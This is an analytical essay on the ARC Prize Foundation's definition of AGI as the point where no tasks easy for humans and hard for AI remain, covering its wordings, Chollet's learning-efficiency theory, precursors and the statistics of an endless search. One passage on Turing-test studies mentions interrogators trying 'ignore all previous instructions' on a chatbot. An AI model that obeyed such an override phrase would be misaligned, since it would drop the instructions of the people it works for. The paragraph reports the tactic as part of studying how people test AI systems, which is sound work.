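# The claim that general AI arrives when no tasks easy for humans and hard for AI remain

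## What the claim says

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI systems, holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived once nobody can find a task that is easy for people but that AI systems fail. AGI means an AI system whose ability is general rather than narrow. A program that plays only Go is narrow, however well it plays. There is no agreed standard for "general", and another popular definition of AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. In *ARC-AGI Series*, the page about its tests, the Foundation calls that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a task.

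François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first of the Foundation's benchmarks in 2019. It was a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a million-dollar contest for an open-source program that could solve the benchmark. In January 2025 they announced in a letter (ARC Prize, 2025) that the contest would become a foundation with Greg Kamradt as its president. There are now three benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

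### An easy task

In an invented puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees three pairs of grids with some cells coloured in. The left-hand grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background. Some outlines are closed loops, and others have a gap. The right-hand grid has the same outlines, but yellow fills the inside of each closed loop. The solver then gets a fourth left-hand grid, with new outlines in new places, and has to draw its right-hand partner cell by cell without being told the rule. Once a person sees that yellow goes only inside closed loops, they just have to colour in the cells.

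Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each is meant to have its own rule, so that a solver cannot solve the whole set with one trick. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest benchmark.

The puzzle about loops requires only that a solver see an outline as one thing and grasp the difference between inside and outside. ARC Prize, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, calls such notions core knowledge: things that people have at birth or pick up very early with hardly any teaching. Kamradt listed four kinds in a mid-2025 talk, AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before* (2025): counting up to ten, basic geometry, recognising objects as units, and recognising that other agents are at work. For ARC-AGI-3 the designers also banned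 letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A question in written English would favour people who read English and systems trained on a great deal of it. By relying on core knowledge alone, ARC Prize hopes to test people and AI systems on comparable terms.

### The published wordings

"Easy for humans, hard for AI" is a rule for choosing puzzles. ARC Prize described it in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) as a design guideline that the second benchmark shares with the first. By December 2024 Chollet was also using it to say what AGI would be. That month a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored far above the company's earlier models on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet wrote that the benchmark was "now saturating". A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them from people or from each other. As ARC-AGI-1 approached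 saturation, he gave a criterion for AGI that did not depend on any particular test. Two other versions of the criterion followed within eight months.

- December 2024: Chollet, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), wrote that people will know AGI is here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible".
- March 2025: ARC Prize (2025), in its post launching ARC-AGI-2, defined the gap as the tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. AGI comes when the gap "is zero", when there are "no remaining tasks, we can find that challenge AI".
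- July 2025: Kamradt, in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, said that AGI is here once the people searching run out of new problems "that humans can do and AI cannot". He called this "an observational definition". He also gave a second definition, that an AI system should match the learning efficiency of a human, and ARC Prize uses both.

The earlier version stayed in use after the later ones appeared. Knoop quoted Chollet's sentence unchanged in December 2025, in the contest results from ARC Prize (2025). The three versions are not equivalent, so an argument that works against one may not work against another.

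Kamradt's version omits the word "easy". It refers to problems that humans "can do", and some humans can do heart surgery or prove new theorems. Read literally, it means that AGI won't arrive until AI systems match the best specialist in every field, which is a far higher bar than colouring in loops. He probably didn't intend this, because he was answering questions aloud and, in the same interview, set ARC apart from benchmarks that rely on what he called "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems. But a theorem that one mathematician can prove and no AI system can would count against AGI having arrived on Kamradt's wording, while it would be irrelevant on Chollet's.

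The wording shifts in a similar way between "hard for AI" and "AI cannot". The January 2025 letter used "hard/slow", so a task might count even if a system solves it after hours of computing. Some such allowance seems unavoidable. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize conceded that brute-force search, which tries one possibility after another until something fits, could eventually solve its grid puzzles given unlimited time and resources. If "cannot" meant "cannot even with unlimited time and resources", those puzzles would never have belonged to the gap. The claim therefore needs a limit on time or money, and none of the three wordings contains one.

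Versions of the claim also differ on which people must find the tasks easy. Chollet specified "regular humans". Kamradt said "humans", and added that "the average human can do these tasks". He later told Scientific American that the average person scored 66 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but that the pooled answers of five to ten people would contain a correct one for every puzzle. So "humans can do it" might mean that a typical person can, or that somebody in a small group can. Many puzzles will meet only the second standard.

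The most consequential distinction is between whether any tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI exist, and whether anybody can find one. The March 2025 sentence treats these as the same. If no such task exists, nobody can find one, but people can also fail to find one because they ran out of ideas or money, or looked in the wrong place. Chollet's "impossible" is closer to the stronger condition, that no such task exists, since somebody could in principle create any task that does. Kamradt's version is entirely about finding tasks, so anyone can observe whether the searchers succeed. He named the searchers as ARC Prize "or humanity in general", and a failure by ARC Prize, a small non-profit, would be much weaker evidence that no such tasks remain than a failure by everybody.

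Finally, all three wordings cover tasks or problems of any kind, while the benchmarks cover a narrow range. Folding laundry and noticing that a friend is joking are easy for most adults. Kamradt's examples of human learning in the interview were speaking English, driving a car and riding a bike. None of these could appear in an ARC benchmark, which admits only self-contained puzzles and games with a result that a computer can check. In his talk, he presented the gap as something researchers can measure, so that they can "quantify that class of problems" and point others towards it. If the gap covers only quantifiable puzzles, it could close even if no AI system could ride a bike. If it covers all easy tasks, ARC Prize has so far sampled only a small part of them.

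### The claim as two sets

Let $E$ be the set of tasks that are easy for people and $H$ the set of tasks that are hard for AI. The human-AI gap is their overlap, $E \cap H$, and the claim is:

$$\text{AGI exists} \iff E \cap H = \varnothing$$

The claim concerns only tasks that are both easy for humans ($E$) and hard for AI ($H$). Champion-level Go is in neither set, because few people can play at that level and AI systems can, so AI victories at Go have no bearing on whether such tasks remain. A problem that neither people nor machines can solve is in $H$ but not in $E$. When an audience member asked Kamradt about such problems, he said they were out of scope and belonged to a conversation about superintelligence.

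The set of tasks easy for humans, $E$, stays roughly fixed because people change slowly. The set of tasks hard for AI, $H$, shrinks as developers build better systems, so any statement about the gap needs a date. In *ARC-AGI-3* the Foundation calls the gap "definitionally a moving target".

$H$ must also be defined for one system at a time. Suppose the only tasks easy for humans were grid puzzles and small games, and one AI system solved all the puzzles but none of the games, while another did the reverse. None of these tasks would be hard for AI as a whole, yet neither system would be general. So the sensible reading is that AGI exists when the overlap is empty for at least one system. This isn't explicit in any of the wordings, but Chollet applied the idea this way when he judged o3 by the tasks it failed.

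The double arrow joins two statements that can come apart:

- The necessity half: if any task remains in the overlap, AGI has not arrived.
- The sufficiency half: if the overlap is empty, AGI has arrived.

In July 2025, Kamradt asserted the sufficiency half of the claim and then the necessity half, linking them with the words "The flip side is also true". In his talk he had asserted only the necessity half. Chollet's sentence and the one from March 2025 assert sufficiency, because both are about the day AGI arrives.

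In practice, people have relied almost entirely on the necessity half of the claim. Chollet denied that o3 was AGI in the same ARC Prize post that contains his criterion, and gave as a reason that it "still fails on some very easy tasks". A year later, Knoop returned to the criterion and described ARC Prize's method as repeatedly improving its benchmarks to drive the gap to zero. He asked whether AGI was here and answered "Not yet". The necessity half is easier to apply because a single task that children can do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not AGI. Applying the sufficiency half requires showing that no such task remains in a very large and poorly mapped set of tasks.

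The main objections to the claim also divide between its sufficiency half and its necessity half. One objection to sufficiency is that the search for new tasks has no natural end, so nobody could ever declare that no tasks easy for humans and hard for AI remain. Necessity is open to the objection that a determined searcher can trip up any system, however general, so a leftover failure proves little. The complaint that easy tasks have little to do with useful work is mostly about sufficiency, since a system might manage everything that people find easy and still be no good as an engineer. A critic who cares only about useful work could also object to necessity, and ask why failure at a coloured puzzle should disqualify a system that does the engineering. Refuting one half does not refute the other, so a person could consistently hold that a remaining gap rules AGI out and that closing it would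 not show that AGI had arrived.

### Why a passed benchmark is not the criterion

Neither half of the claim is about a benchmark score. A benchmark is a sample $B$ of tasks that ARC Prize believes are in the overlap at the time of release. When a system solves all of $B$, those tasks leave $H$ for that system, but the rest of the overlap remains. A system can therefore score perfectly while a large gap remains.

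A reader could fairly infer from some of the publicity for ARC-AGI that full marks would mean general intelligence. At the contest's launch in 2024, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI as the only AI test "which measures general intelligence". In April 2026 the news site Semafor reported on ARC-AGI-3 under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Chollet was more modest in that coverage, saying that a rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

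ARC Prize has never said that passing one of its benchmarks proves AGI, and its staff have repeatedly denied it. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", and added that ARC Prize had already said dozens of times that year that the benchmark was not an acid test. Kamradt told Scientific American that ARC-AGI-1 shows whether a system can generalise within a limited domain, and that "we do not claim this is AGI". ARC Prize kept to this position in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, its newest benchmark, in one of two test set-ups. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the system AGI. It noted that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and are far less complex than the real world.

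## The case for the definition

The argument for the claim starts from a theory of intelligence that is older than any of the claim's three wordings. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to test skill at particular tasks, often board games or video games, and treat high skill as a sign of intelligence. High skill usually is a sign of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess could have learned many other things instead. But a chess program may have learned nothing, because its programmers can write in the rules, a way of scoring positions and a search through possible moves.

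In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use in chess, including planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Researchers hoped that a program would need them too, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without them. A machine can therefore play chess without any of the general abilities that make it possible to learn the game.

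Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's term, by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it. In the extreme case, a system could be a giant lookup table that finds the most similar stored situation and copies the stored move. With enough entries, it would play any video game well but have almost no ability to handle anything new. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

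### Intelligence as a rate of learning

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Each term has a technical meaning:

- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Somebody has to choose it and decide how much each task matters. For human-like intelligence, tasks that play no part in human life get no weight.
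- Skill is how well the learner's finished strategy performs, on average, in situations that come up after training.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before it starts to practise.
- Experience is the amount of useful information that practice provides and that the learner has not yet absorbed. If a slow learner needs the same lesson five times, all five count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the priors nor the practice supplies, so the learner has to go beyond both.

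The shares are fractions of the shortest computer program that would solve the task. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

$$\omega\,\theta \sum_{C} p_C \,\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

Here $\omega$ is the value of the task, $\theta$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $GD$, $P$ and $E$ are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. The sum runs over every course of practice $C$ that brings the learner to that level, and each is weighted by its probability $p_C$. A learner who reaches that level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

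Suppose two people learn an invented card game with a value of 1, and both are certain to reach a skill of 0.9. Each starts with 0.3 of the solution, from general knowledge of cards. The practice games contain another 0.2, and the players must work out the remaining 0.5 for situations that never came up in practice. The fast learner takes in each lesson the first time. The slow learner takes in each lesson only on the sixth time, so the slow learner's experience comes to six times 0.2, or 1.2. A third player is a program whose author wrote the whole strategy into it.

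| Player | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pre-written program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

All three play equally well. The fast learner scores three times as high as the slow one, and the program scores zero because it never had to go beyond what its author gave it.

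Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and Chollet thought it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, at a fixed level of skill, on tasks that all of them can learn. ARC relies on core knowledge in an attempt to keep priors similar.

He also said that he meant his definition to be useful, not to be the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That weaker position is enough for the necessity half of ARC Prize's claim, because a system that learns inefficiently would lack something that belongs to intelligence. The sufficiency half requires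 that intelligence be nothing more than efficient learning. Otherwise, a system could learn as well as any person and still lack part of intelligence.

### From learning to the gap

ARC Prize's posts and talks contain the pieces of an argument that leads from this theory to the observational definition. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People are the only known case of general intelligence, so they set the standard.
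2. A task that people find easy, and that needs little special knowledge, tests the ability to learn.
3. An AI system that fails such a task therefore lacks some learning ability that people have.
4. If nobody can find such a failure, nobody can name an ability that the system still lacks, and there is no reason left to deny that it is AGI.

ARC Prize calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence". A single example proves general intelligence is possible, but it can't show which features of the human mind are essential to it. Chollet himself stressed how specialised human thinking is. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He thought people solve such problems with perceptual strategies that rely on brain systems evolved for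 navigation. A machine with the opposite strengths might be just as general, yet it would fail a task that people find easy.

His answer was that a measure of intelligence always needs a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope people can meaningfully assess. The argument therefore also assumes that "general" means at least as broad as human ability. Given that assumption, it follows almost immediately that closing the gap is necessary for general AI, because a system that fails at something easy for people lacks the breadth of human ability. Someone who thinks a very different kind of mind could be general has no reason to accept the assumption.

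The inference from failure on such tasks to a missing learning ability also needs support. It is appealing because a lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure. A system that fails a doctoral-level physics question may simply not know the physics, and one that passes may have trained on similar questions. Coloured-grid puzzles require no such knowledge. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field offers an exact check on answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in this way. That contrast is too strong in general, because people also reason badly about subjects they have never studied, but it is more convincing for puzzles that need no subject knowledge.

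Still, a system can fail an easy puzzle for reasons other than poor learning. It might misread the grid or lack a piece of core knowledge that people have. Chollet warned that systems with fewer priors than a test assumes start at a disadvantage. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, reports that in a study of people solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the puzzles that people found harder were not the ones that AI systems found harder. The survey takes this to mean that the systems rely on surface features and not on abstract reasoning. But if the puzzles measured a single ability that people have and machines lack, the puzzles that demand most of it should be hard for both. The finding fits better with people and machines solving puzzles differently, in which case a failure doesn't reveal which ability is missing. In ARC Prize's post of December 2024, Chollet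 said that o3's failures on easy tasks indicated "fundamental differences with human intelligence", which is a weaker claim than that it lacks the ability to learn.

If "general" means as broad as people, a system that can't do something easy for people isn't general, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for researchers who want to repair the system than for deciding whether it is AGI.

The hardest step to defend is the last one, which infers general AI from the absence of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. The difficulty comes from Chollet's own theory. If developers can produce skill at any known task, they can produce it at easy tasks too. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they might do it. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the benchmark, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked, repeating the process for millions of puzzles. By the time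 the model is given a real test puzzle, it has trained on so many similar ones that it has little left to learn.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC or its code for matching numbers to colours, yet the model used that code correctly in its reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that exposure.

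The best reply is that people searching for such tasks can invent new ones. Developers can prepare for puzzles that resemble the published ones, but they can't prepare in the same way for a task that somebody invents next week. In 2019 Chollet called for tests of "developer-aware generalisation", meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before, and he noted that such tests need a constant supply of new tasks. One of his suggestions was a "teacher" program that would keep inventing new, challenging but solvable tasks for a "student" program. If people take over the teacher's job, and the tasks must also be easy for people, the result is close to the criterion he published in 2024.

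On this view, a system that copes with every new task anyone can think of must be learning, because no stock of training data could have covered them all. This follows only if the tasks are new to the system. Core knowledge is a small set of notions, so a developer who trains a model on enough combinations of them might leave little that is unfamiliar. The tasks must also be varied enough to test every kind of learning. ARC-AGI-3's games are meant to take people about 20 minutes, whereas learning a new job takes months. If an AI system learned well for 20 minutes but could not build on what it learned last week, short games alone would not reveal this.

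### Whether the two definitions agree

ARC Prize connected the learning-efficiency definition with the observational one in a March 2025 post. It wrote that the human-AI gap "reveals what's missing for general intelligence", which it identified as the ability to learn new skills highly efficiently. On this view, AGI consists of efficient learning, and the gap shows that a system can't yet learn that way. Kamradt described the observational definition to Scientific American as an "alternative", which suggests that he expects both definitions to give the same answer.

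An AI system could match humans on every task they find easy without learning efficiently, by using exhaustive search or enormous amounts of training. ARC Prize has said that solving its puzzles by brute force "would not represent true intelligence", so it would reject a system that had succeeded only that way.

A system could also meet the learning-efficiency definition of AGI before it meets the observational one. If it learned exactly as fast as a child, it would meet the learning-efficiency definition on the day it was switched on, while still failing at nearly everything that adults find easy. After 20 years of experience, it might fail at none of those things and so meet the observational definition too.

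One way to reconcile the definitions is to include efficiency in the task. ARC-AGI-3 does this by counting moves. A system beats the benchmark only if, on games it has never seen, it needs no more moves on average than people do, so winning every game after thousands of mistakes is not enough. "Learn this game in about as many moves as a person" is a task that is easy for people, and if every task in the gap had a similar limit, an inefficient system could not close the gap.

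*ARC-AGI-3* does not, however, count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model, so a system can compute a great deal between moves. The move count also excludes everything that happened before the game began, so a model that had practised on a billion similar games could match people's move counts, although Chollet's formula would give it a low score. Kamradt said in his talk for AI Engineer that he would ideally measure intelligence against the energy and training data a system uses, but that neither figure is readily accessible for closed models. Cost and the number of moves serve as substitutes.

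The definitions also differ in whether they allow for degrees. Chollet wrote in 2019 that general intelligence "is not a binary property" but a spectrum, and he called it "conceptually unsound" to pursue AGI in an absolute sense. Five years later he described how people will know that AGI "is here". The two statements are compatible if AGI means reaching a particular point on the spectrum, where a system learns as broadly and efficiently as a person. He had allowed in 2019 that systems might gradually get there. But under the observational definition, a system with one strange weakness and a system with thousands both simply fall short of AGI. Efficiency comes in degrees, so measuring it could, at least in principle, show how far each system has to go.

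### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea behind the necessity half appears in a 1637 passage by René Descartes, which Chollet quotes. Descartes imagined machines that do some things as well as people or better, but "would inevitably fail in others". He wrote that these failures would show that the machines did not act through understanding. ARC Prize uses the same kind of evidence but expects the failures to end one day, while Descartes was sure they never would.

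Alan Turing proposed a procedure for finding a machine's failures in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask for a poem, a sum or a chess move, so the machine's builders can't prepare for a fixed list of questions. ARC Prize's criterion is open-ended in the same way. But it doesn't require a system to imitate people, whereas Turing's machine has to pass for a person and so would have to hide any ability to do sums faster than people can.

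Chollet criticised the Turing test for leaving the measurement of intelligence to "unreliable human judges" with no clear definition or procedure, and he noted that Turing meant it largely as a device in a philosophical argument. The observational definition also depends on human judgement, since people decide what to try next. But in an ARC benchmark, at least, a computer can check whether a grid is correct, so people don't judge the answers.

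The closest precursor comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who helped to popularise the term AGI. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter summed up some 70 definitions of intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a universal measure, and Chollet criticised them for rejecting human beings as the reference point. By October 2023, when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg had moved towards that reference point. He explained that his universal measure left open how much weight to give each environment, and that the natural choice was to favour the kinds of environments people live in.

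Legg told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for one, he would start with a wide range of tasks on which human performance is known. If the machine passed, people would look for a task that humans can typically do and the machine can't. He conceded that such a task might exist even if they never found it. But if they can't find one "with some effort", he said, "then for all practical purposes, you have an AGI".

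Legg gave more detail in December 2025 in an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. The first round of testing might contain thousands of tasks, and the system would fail if it got even one wrong. A team would then get "a month or two" to find a weakness and could look inside the system. That could make the search much more effective, because the team could look for signs of a weakness before inventing a task to expose it.

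Legg reached this test from a different theory. He cares about how well a system performs over a broad range of tasks, whereas Chollet cares about how efficiently it learned to perform. Their agreement gives the test some support, since a person can find it reasonable without accepting Chollet's formula. It also means that passing the test is not specific evidence of efficient learning. Legg does count learning among the things to test, though. In the same podcast, he said that AI systems were still bad at picking up new skills over an extended period, and that anyone starting a new job has to do this.

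Legg's version is clearer than ARC Prize's about the standard a system must meet. He calls a system that passes "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for one that can also match the most exceptional human achievements, such as a new theory in physics. Failing to prove a theorem that only one mathematician can prove would therefore count against full AGI but not against minimal AGI. He has been less consistent about how many failures are allowed. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AGI forecasts, quotes a social media post in which Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on "virtually all" the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus objected that this moved the goalposts. Whatever Legg intended, a definition that says "virtually all" drops the necessity half of the claim, because a system could then be AGI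 while people still knew of easy tasks that it failed.

### A guide for research

ARC Prize also defends its definition as a practical tool. Chollet argued that goals and benchmarks are among the strongest drivers of scientific progress, and that AI research needed a definition precise enough to guide it. Kamradt relies on the same idea when he seeks to point researchers towards the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI.

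The launch of ARC-AGI-2 shows how this might work. ARC Prize described three kinds of puzzle that the reasoning systems of early 2025 failed to solve. In the first, a shape stood for something else, such as an instruction, and the systems noticed its symmetry but not its meaning. The second required several rules that affected one another, and in the third the right rule depended on the context. Each kind gives researchers a specific problem to work on. A definition based on economic value is less helpful here, because learning that a system can't yet do half of all paid work doesn't explain what is wrong with it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, similarly presents ARC-AGI-3 as a way of identifying what AGI still requires. It lists exploration, planning, memory and the ability to acquire goals among the capabilities needed for the benchmark's games.

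This is a good reason to look for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, but a much weaker reason to believe that AGI will have arrived when none remain. Such tasks show developers what to fix. Running out of them would show only that testers have no more failures to report.

The guidance can also mislead researchers. Chollet warned that when researchers optimise for a single measure, they tend to find shortcuts that neglect everything else. A company that learns that its model fails at puzzles with symbols may find it easier to generate a million such puzzles than to build a better learner. Training on those puzzles would shrink the gap without teaching anyone much about intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers must make their private test tasks unlike anything in the public examples. Chollet saw the risk from the start. He expected that a program that solved ARC at a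 human level could learn a wide range of other human tasks, but he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess.

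## The objection that the search has no end

Suppose researchers keep reporting easy tasks that AI systems fail, and developers keep fixing the failures, until nobody has any left to report. According to the sufficiency half of ARC Prize's claim, AGI would then have arrived, even though AI systems might still fail any number of easy tasks that nobody has found.

### One failure and a million passes

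To show that the gap is not empty, a researcher needs one task, some people who find it easy and an AI system that fails it. ARC Prize had far more than that in December 2024. Even in its most expensive set-up, o3 failed about 9 per cent of the 400 public puzzles in its test, and ARC Prize called those puzzles straightforward for humans. To show that the gap is empty, somebody would have to establish that a system succeeds at every task people find easy, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. With $E$ for the easy tasks and $H$ for the ones that are hard for AI, the two statements are:

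$$\exists t:\ t \in E \text{ and } t \in H \qquad\qquad \forall t \in E:\ t \notin H$$

A single example proves the statement on the left, but a list of examples proves the one on the right only if it covers all of $E$. Similarly, in software testing, a crash proves that a program has a bug, but a week without crashes doesn't prove that it has none.

Some families of easy tasks are finite. An ARC grid has at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, so there are $10^{900}$ different grids of the largest size. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but even a tiny fraction of $10^{900}$ is more than anyone could test. People can also change the format, as ARC Prize did when it moved from grids to games. The objection therefore requires only that easy tasks vastly outnumber the tests anyone could run, not that there are infinitely many.

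Kamradt's wording seems to avoid the problem because it requires only that searchers find no such task, but taken literally, it has the odd consequence that a system can stop being AGI without changing. For example, nobody might find a failure in spring, and then in autumn somebody might invent a simple game that the same system can't play. On Kamradt's wording, the system was AGI in spring but not in autumn, whereas on Chollet's, it was never AGI and people were mistaken in spring. It makes more sense to treat "no such task exists" as the claim and "we have found none" as evidence for it, with the strength of that evidence depending on the search.

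### How much a clean record shows

If the test tasks are a random sample from some pool, elementary statistics gives an answer. The figures here are a fresh calculation, not ARC Prize's. Let $p$ be the share of tasks in the pool that defeat the system. The chance that it passes $n$ randomly drawn tasks without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance of seeing no failures in 120 tasks falls to 5 per cent when the true failure rate $p$ is about 2.5 per cent, and it is even lower at higher rates. Statisticians therefore call 2.5 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. That bound still allows about 25,000 failures in a pool of a million easy tasks.

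Rare failures are easy to miss. If the system still fails 0.1 per cent of the tasks in the pool, a random sample of 120 will contain none of them about 89 per cent of the time. A tester needs to sample about 3,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

| Random tasks passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
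|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 89% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A small test with no failures should therefore change people's minds very little about rare failures. Someone might start out thinking that failure rates of 0.1 per cent and zero are equally likely. After 120 passes, that person should still put the chance of the 0.1 per cent rate at about 47 per cent. After 3,000 passes, it drops to about 5 per cent.

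These bounds apply only to the pool that the tasks came from, so testing a system on 120 random grid puzzles measures only how well it solves puzzles of that kind. If such puzzles made up a tenth of all easy tasks, a system could solve every one of them and still fail the other 90 per cent. A larger sample of grid puzzles wouldn't show how well a system plays games either, unless there were a separate reason to think that both rely on the same ability. In July 2025, when reasoning models had already made progress on the grids, Kamradt told Scientific American that in ARC Prize's internal testing no AI system had beaten even one level of the new games.

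Variety within a format helps somewhat, because a varied set tests more skills. In his talk for AI Engineer, Kamradt said that ARC-AGI-2 has over a thousand tasks and that no two require the same skill. But its designers chose those skills, so the set can't contain a kind of task that none of them thought of.

Nobody has a pool of all the tasks that people find easy, and it isn't clear what one would look like. If every possible maze counts as a separate task, mazes could outnumber all the other tasks. If mazes count as one task, it isn't obvious how to score a system that solves most but not all of them. A phrase such as "0.1 per cent of easy tasks" therefore means nothing until somebody decides how to sample the tasks. In an infinite pool, even a failure rate of exactly zero would not show that there are no failures, just as the share of whole numbers that are squares tends to zero although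 there are infinitely many squares. Sampling can support the conclusion that failures are rare, but the sufficiency half of the claim requires that there be none.

### When to stop looking

None of the published wordings specifies how many people must search, how long they must try or how much they may spend. Without a stopping rule, people can search forever and never accept that a general system is general, or they can stop too soon and accept one that isn't. *AGITB* (2025), which proposes a different test for AGI, warns that a moving goalpost could lead people to dismiss a genuine AGI. It still holds that a good test should be intuitive for humans and out of reach for machine learning that relies on brute force, pretraining or statistical pattern matching.

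The searchers can also give up too soon. They may fail to find a task only because they are tired or unimaginative, and experiments with the Turing test show how easily this can happen. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play Turing's game with a five-minute limit. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games.

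The interrogators could have asked anything, but they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they made a bizarre remark to see the reaction, or tried a known trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Their job was to spot the human, not to find tasks the machine would fail, so small talk made more sense for them than it would for ARC Prize's puzzle designers. Still, the result reflects the questions people thought of as well as GPT-4.5's abilities.

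Jones and Bergen recognised that a pass in their test amounts to "confirming a null result", which could also happen if interrogators were guessing. So they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could tell a machine from a human. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human in 23 per cent of games, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which shows that they weren't guessing blindly. But interrogators who mistake such a simple program for a person that often are unlikely to notice a subtle weakness in a modern system.

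More time may help. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) let interrogators take as long as they liked. The interrogators took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 out of 37 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. The study used an older model and a different prompt from the experiment that produced the 73 per cent result, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit. Within the study, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a 15-minute replication of the five-minute experiment, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked out the human in only 41 per cent of the games against GPT-5, so an extra ten minutes evidently isn't enough if they ask the wrong questions.

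Another problem is that whoever decides the search is over may have a stake in the decision. A company that sells the system has a reason to stop early, while a foundation that builds the tests has a reason to continue. If both agreed beforehand on a rule for when to stop, it would be harder to suspect either of bias.

### Accepting a claim that nobody can prove

A defender of the definition can reply that science routinely accepts generalisations it cannot prove. Everyone accepts that copper conducts electricity, though nobody has tested every piece of it. A critic who rejects the sufficiency half just because the evidence is finite would have to reject most of physics for the same reason.

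This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker reason to accept that a particular AI system has closed the gap. Pieces of copper are alike in the relevant way, and physicists can explain why copper conducts, whereas easy tasks vary widely and no comparable theory explains when a model that succeeds at one kind of task will succeed at another. A small sample of tasks is more informative about a person because we know a lot about which human abilities tend to occur together. Chollet's example of the chess program shows how assumptions based on that knowledge can fail when researchers apply them to machines.

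Scientific generalisations are also credible because they have passed tests they would probably have failed if they were false. Five minutes of small talk is not such a test, and neither are 120 random tasks if the remaining failures are rare. So the comparison with science supports the definition only if the search would probably have found a failure had there been one.

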